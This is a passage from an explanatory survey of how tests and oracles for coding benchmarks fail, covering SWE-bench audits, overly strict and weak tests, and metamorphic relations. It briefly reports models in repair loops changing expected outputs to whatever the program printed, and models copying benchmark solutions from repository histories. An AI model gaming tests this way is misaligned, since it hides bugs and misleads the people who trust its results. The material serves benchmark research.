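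One issue required seaborn, a plotting library, to handle missing values when fitting a curve to x and y data. The original test had values missing from both x and y. An agent's patch removed the missing values from x and y separately and raised an error if their lengths no longer matched. The patch passed the original test but failed a new one with a value missing only from x.

UTBoost found weak tests for 26 of the 500 Verified tasks. On those tasks, its new tests rejected 92 of the 584 patches that had passed (15.7%). The benchmark's log parser had also misread some test results, for example when a result ran over two lines. Fixing the parser exposed 79 wrongly accepted patches in Verified, almost as many as the new tests had, with a slight overlap between the two groups.

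Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, searched for weak tests more aggressively:

1. A model writes tests from the issue, the developers' patch and the existing tests. It then loosens any that depend on details of that patch, such as the wording of an error message.
2. The system finds lines connected to the patch that no test runs, and the model writes tests for them.
3. The model writes altered versions of the patch that still pass the original tests. Three models vote on whether each version is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves like the developers' patch.
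4. If a wrong version passes the new tests, the model adds a test to reject it. If an equivalent version fails, the model loosens the test responsible.

Thirty leading agents had written 11,041 patches that passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%). The average score fell by 14.56 points, and the first-place agent fell to fifth as its score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%.

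Some of these rejections may be disputable. In one issue, Django, a web framework, had to pass a database password to another program in a new way. The developers' patch converts the password to text first, but 25 agents' patches don't, so they fail a new test with a numeric password. Yu, Cao and colleagues count these patches as wrong, but their summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords, so whether the patches are wrong depends on whether Django should accept such passwords. The vote in step 3 leaves such questions to models.

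### Tests that reject correct patches

In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) described an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests require a particular implementation. One issue asks a tool to show Python's type hints in its diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentions, so a correct patch with a different name fails.
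- In 18.8%, the tests check features that the issue doesn't describe. One task describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests cover two others that the developers fixed at the same time.
- The remaining 5.1% have other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model found hard. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full benchmark.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) checked every task for overly strict tests. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read the issue and the tests and judged whether some reasonable fix would fail. The researchers flagged a task only if both models judged that one would. On tasks where it was already known whether the tests were too strict, this method caught 100 of 112 strict suites and wrongly flagged 4 of 94 sound ones. It flagged 23% of the tasks in Verified and 35% of those in Pro.

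In one flagged task, a date field crashed when someone entered an enormous year. The test requires the repaired field to return exactly "0-0-0", a value the issue doesn't specify. A patch that returns the user's original entry, as the field already does for other invalid dates, also stops the crash but fails the test.

Aggarwal and Hu then had Claude loosen the tests for the flagged tasks. They counted a loosened suite only if the old code still failed it and the developers' patch and the agents' previously passing patches still passed. Of 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests, 61% passed after the loosening.

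Loosening any test lets more patches pass, so the researchers also forced Claude to loosen tests for tasks that neither model had flagged. Of the patches that had failed those tests, 29% then passed. Most of the ones the researchers inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one. The 61% therefore probably includes wrong patches, and Aggarwal and Hu treat the resulting gain of 33 to 60 tasks per agent as an upper limit.

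The stronger tests in SWE-ABS lower the leading agents' scores by an average of 14.56 points, while the looser tests in this experiment raise scores by between 6.6 and 12 points. Both results can be right, since a benchmark's tests can be too weak for some tasks and too strict for others. But the two adjustments can't simply be summed, because a test that SWE-ABS adds might be too strict.

### Where the repository benchmarks stand now

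OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February. Besides the faulty tests, it found that every leading model it examined could recall details of some tasks or their solutions from training. The two problems make each other worse, because a test that requires an unstated name is nearly impossible for a model that works only from the issue but easy for one that remembers the developers' patch. The research group Epoch AI, which had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks contained errors, now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

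OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then withdrew that advice in July 2026. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

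The best score on Pro had meanwhile reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solved every sound task. Lenient tests or remembered or copied solutions could explain this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

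The audits differ on which fault is most common. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that lenient tests were the most common fault in 100 randomly chosen tasks. One task is to let people register on a website by invitation without an email address, but both of its tests supply an address. OpenAI's engineers found lenient tests in only 9.4% of the benchmark. Their filter relied partly on failed attempts, which lenient tests rarely cause, so it may have missed many such tests.

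Developers of newer benchmarks try to filter out bad tasks. *SWEPatchTest* (2026), which evaluates tests that models write for repositories, used a model and human reviewers to check the official tests and kept 461 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks. SWT-bench, an older benchmark of this kind, requires a test that fails before the developers' fix and passes after it. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) counts 433 SWE-bench Verified tasks that suit this format. A test that meets this requirement may still accept a different wrong patch or reject a different correct one, so *SWEPatchTest* also runs the generated tests on candidate patches.

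### When the test writer sees the faulty code

A model that sees program Z while writing tests for it may copy Z's mistake and expect 0 for an all-negative list, so Z would pass the test. HardTests avoids this by showing its test writer a correct solution, but in a repository the available code is often the code being tested, which may be wrong.

In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024), Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis measured how much the code influences a model's judgement. They took tests from 24 Java projects. Each test had an assertion, the line that states the expected result. They showed models the same kind of correct assertion with either the original code or a version containing a small fault, and asked whether the assertion was correct. The table shows how often the models judged the assertion correct when also given the documentation and the surrounding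 class.

| Model | With correct code | With faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 44.31% | 37.18% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55.17% | 39.02% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.33% | 46.58% |
| Codestral | 80.55% | 72.02% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.45% | 65.39% |

Every model did worse with faulty code, although the right answer was "yes" in both columns. GPT-5-mini, the only reasoning model, was the most accurate with correct code, but its accuracy also fell the most with faulty code. The drop was 27 points in the table, where the model had more context, and 19 points when it saw only the method and the test.

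The question is slightly ambiguous, since a "correct" assertion could mean one that the code shown would satisfy. When the researchers warned GPT-4o-mini that the code might contain bugs, it still mostly followed the code. Their experiments on writing assertions used only correct code, so they don't show how often a model would copy a fault into a new test.

Descriptive names also help models infer the intended behaviour. When the researchers replaced informative test names such as `shouldThrowForExistingPath` with `test0`, and variable names with `var0` and so on, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy at recognising correct assertions fell from 62.5% to 47.1%. Documentation can help too, but Liang and colleagues point out in their survey that a description generated from faulty code just repeats the fault in another form.

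Repair loops carry the same risk, because the model can make a failing test pass by changing the expected output to whatever the program printed, which removes the evidence of any bug. Liang and colleagues recommend requiring different evidence to change a test's expected result than to repair its setup. Copying the program's output is reasonable for regression tests, which check that a later change doesn't alter behaviour that people already trust.

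### Writing the oracle from requirements

The obvious remedy is to hide the code from the model. Ma and Eisty (2026) tried this in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, using ten real bugs from a Java library. For each bug, they compared the code before and after the fix, described the intended behaviour in plain language, and wrote their own reference oracle. They then gave five models the description and the method's name and format, but no code or examples, and had them write Java programs to compute the expected results.

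| Model | Agreement with the reference oracle | Agreement with the library's code |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88.9% | 85.9% |
| Llama-3 | 87.0% | 84.6% |
| Qwen-3 | 83.8% | 80.8% |
| Gemma-3n | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Mistral-7B (nine bugs) | 66.2% | 64.4% |

Four of the five models agreed more often with the stated requirement than with the code, as one would hope, but the differences were small. Even the best model was wrong roughly one time in nine. All five made no mistakes on a time-zone bug but struggled with a bug that required choosing a number type by counting digits.

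This pilot study covered one library and used fairly old models. The researchers also wrote the requirements after seeing the fixes, so the descriptions may be clearer about the disputed behaviour than a normal requirement or bug report. Their reference oracle matched the library's code on only 95.8% of the cases, which shows that people, too, can interpret a requirement differently from how the code implements it.

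### Tasks with no single right output

Some tasks have no known best answer. Connecting all the points of a network at the lowest cost is a standard exercise, but if each point can have only a few links, no known method efficiently finds the best solution for large networks. A program can still check that a proposed network follows the rules and add up its cost.

He, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierSmith*, turn contest problems into tasks of this kind and score each solution against a baseline, which can be as simple as a random legal answer. If a lower value is better, a solution with value v and a baseline with value b give the score

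max(0, (b − v) / max(v, b)).

With a baseline cost of 100, a solution that costs 80 scores 0.2, and one that costs 120 scores 0. Computing the score doesn't require knowing the best possible cost. But the choice of baseline affects how well the score separates solutions. With a baseline of 1,000, solutions that cost 80 and 100 would score 0.92 and 0.90, a difference of only 0.02.

One agent writes the test inputs and another writes the verifier, the program that computes the score. Each uses the other's work and ten sampled solutions to find its own mistakes. If a solution crashes or prints something unreadable on an input, the test writer treats the input as invalid and revises it. If all the solutions get similar scores, or the better ones score lower, the other agent revises the verifier. The system discards a task if the agents don't settle on the inputs and verifier within a fixed number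 of rounds.

He, Mang and colleagues report that only 10% of the candidates entering this stage produce a validated pair of tests and verifier. This seems inconsistent with their settings, which send 100 candidates per round to this stage and keep 50. The procedure can also go wrong without either agent noticing. A bug in the solution may cause a crash, leading the test writer to throw away a useful input. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the solutions, the tests and the verifiers, so all three may share the same misreading.

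Training results provide the evidence that the scores are useful. A small Qwen model trained on 200 of these tasks rose from 1.80 to 10.62 on FrontierCS, a benchmark of open-ended problems scored out of 100. It reached 5.38 when trained on 200 ordinary HardTests problems and 3.04 when trained with random rewards. Each trained result is the best from several points during training, which inflates all three. The larger gain from these tasks suggests that the scores carry real information, but it doesn't show how many of the verifiers are right.

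### Checking a property instead of an answer

A partial oracle checks a property that any correct result must have, without computing the result itself. For a function that sorts a list, Liang and colleagues suggest checking that the output is in order, that it contains the same items as the input, and, if required, that the original list is unchanged. The last check works only if the test copies the list before sorting. These checks accept any valid order for tied items.

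A metamorphic relation is a property that must hold between two runs of a program. In *Maximum Subarray Sum*, adding 1 to every number raises the sum of every non-empty subarray by at least 1, so the answer must also rise by at least 1. Z prints 0 for both −3, −1, −2 and −2, 0, −1, so at least one output must be wrong. A test can detect this without the correct answer for either input.

The choice of relation matters as much as the choice of input. Reversing the list should leave the answer unchanged, but Z passes that check on every list. A relation is also valid only under certain conditions. Adding 1 makes the input invalid if the list already contains 10⁹, the largest number allowed. If the problem allowed the empty run, the correct answer for both lists would be 0, so correct programs would violate the relation.
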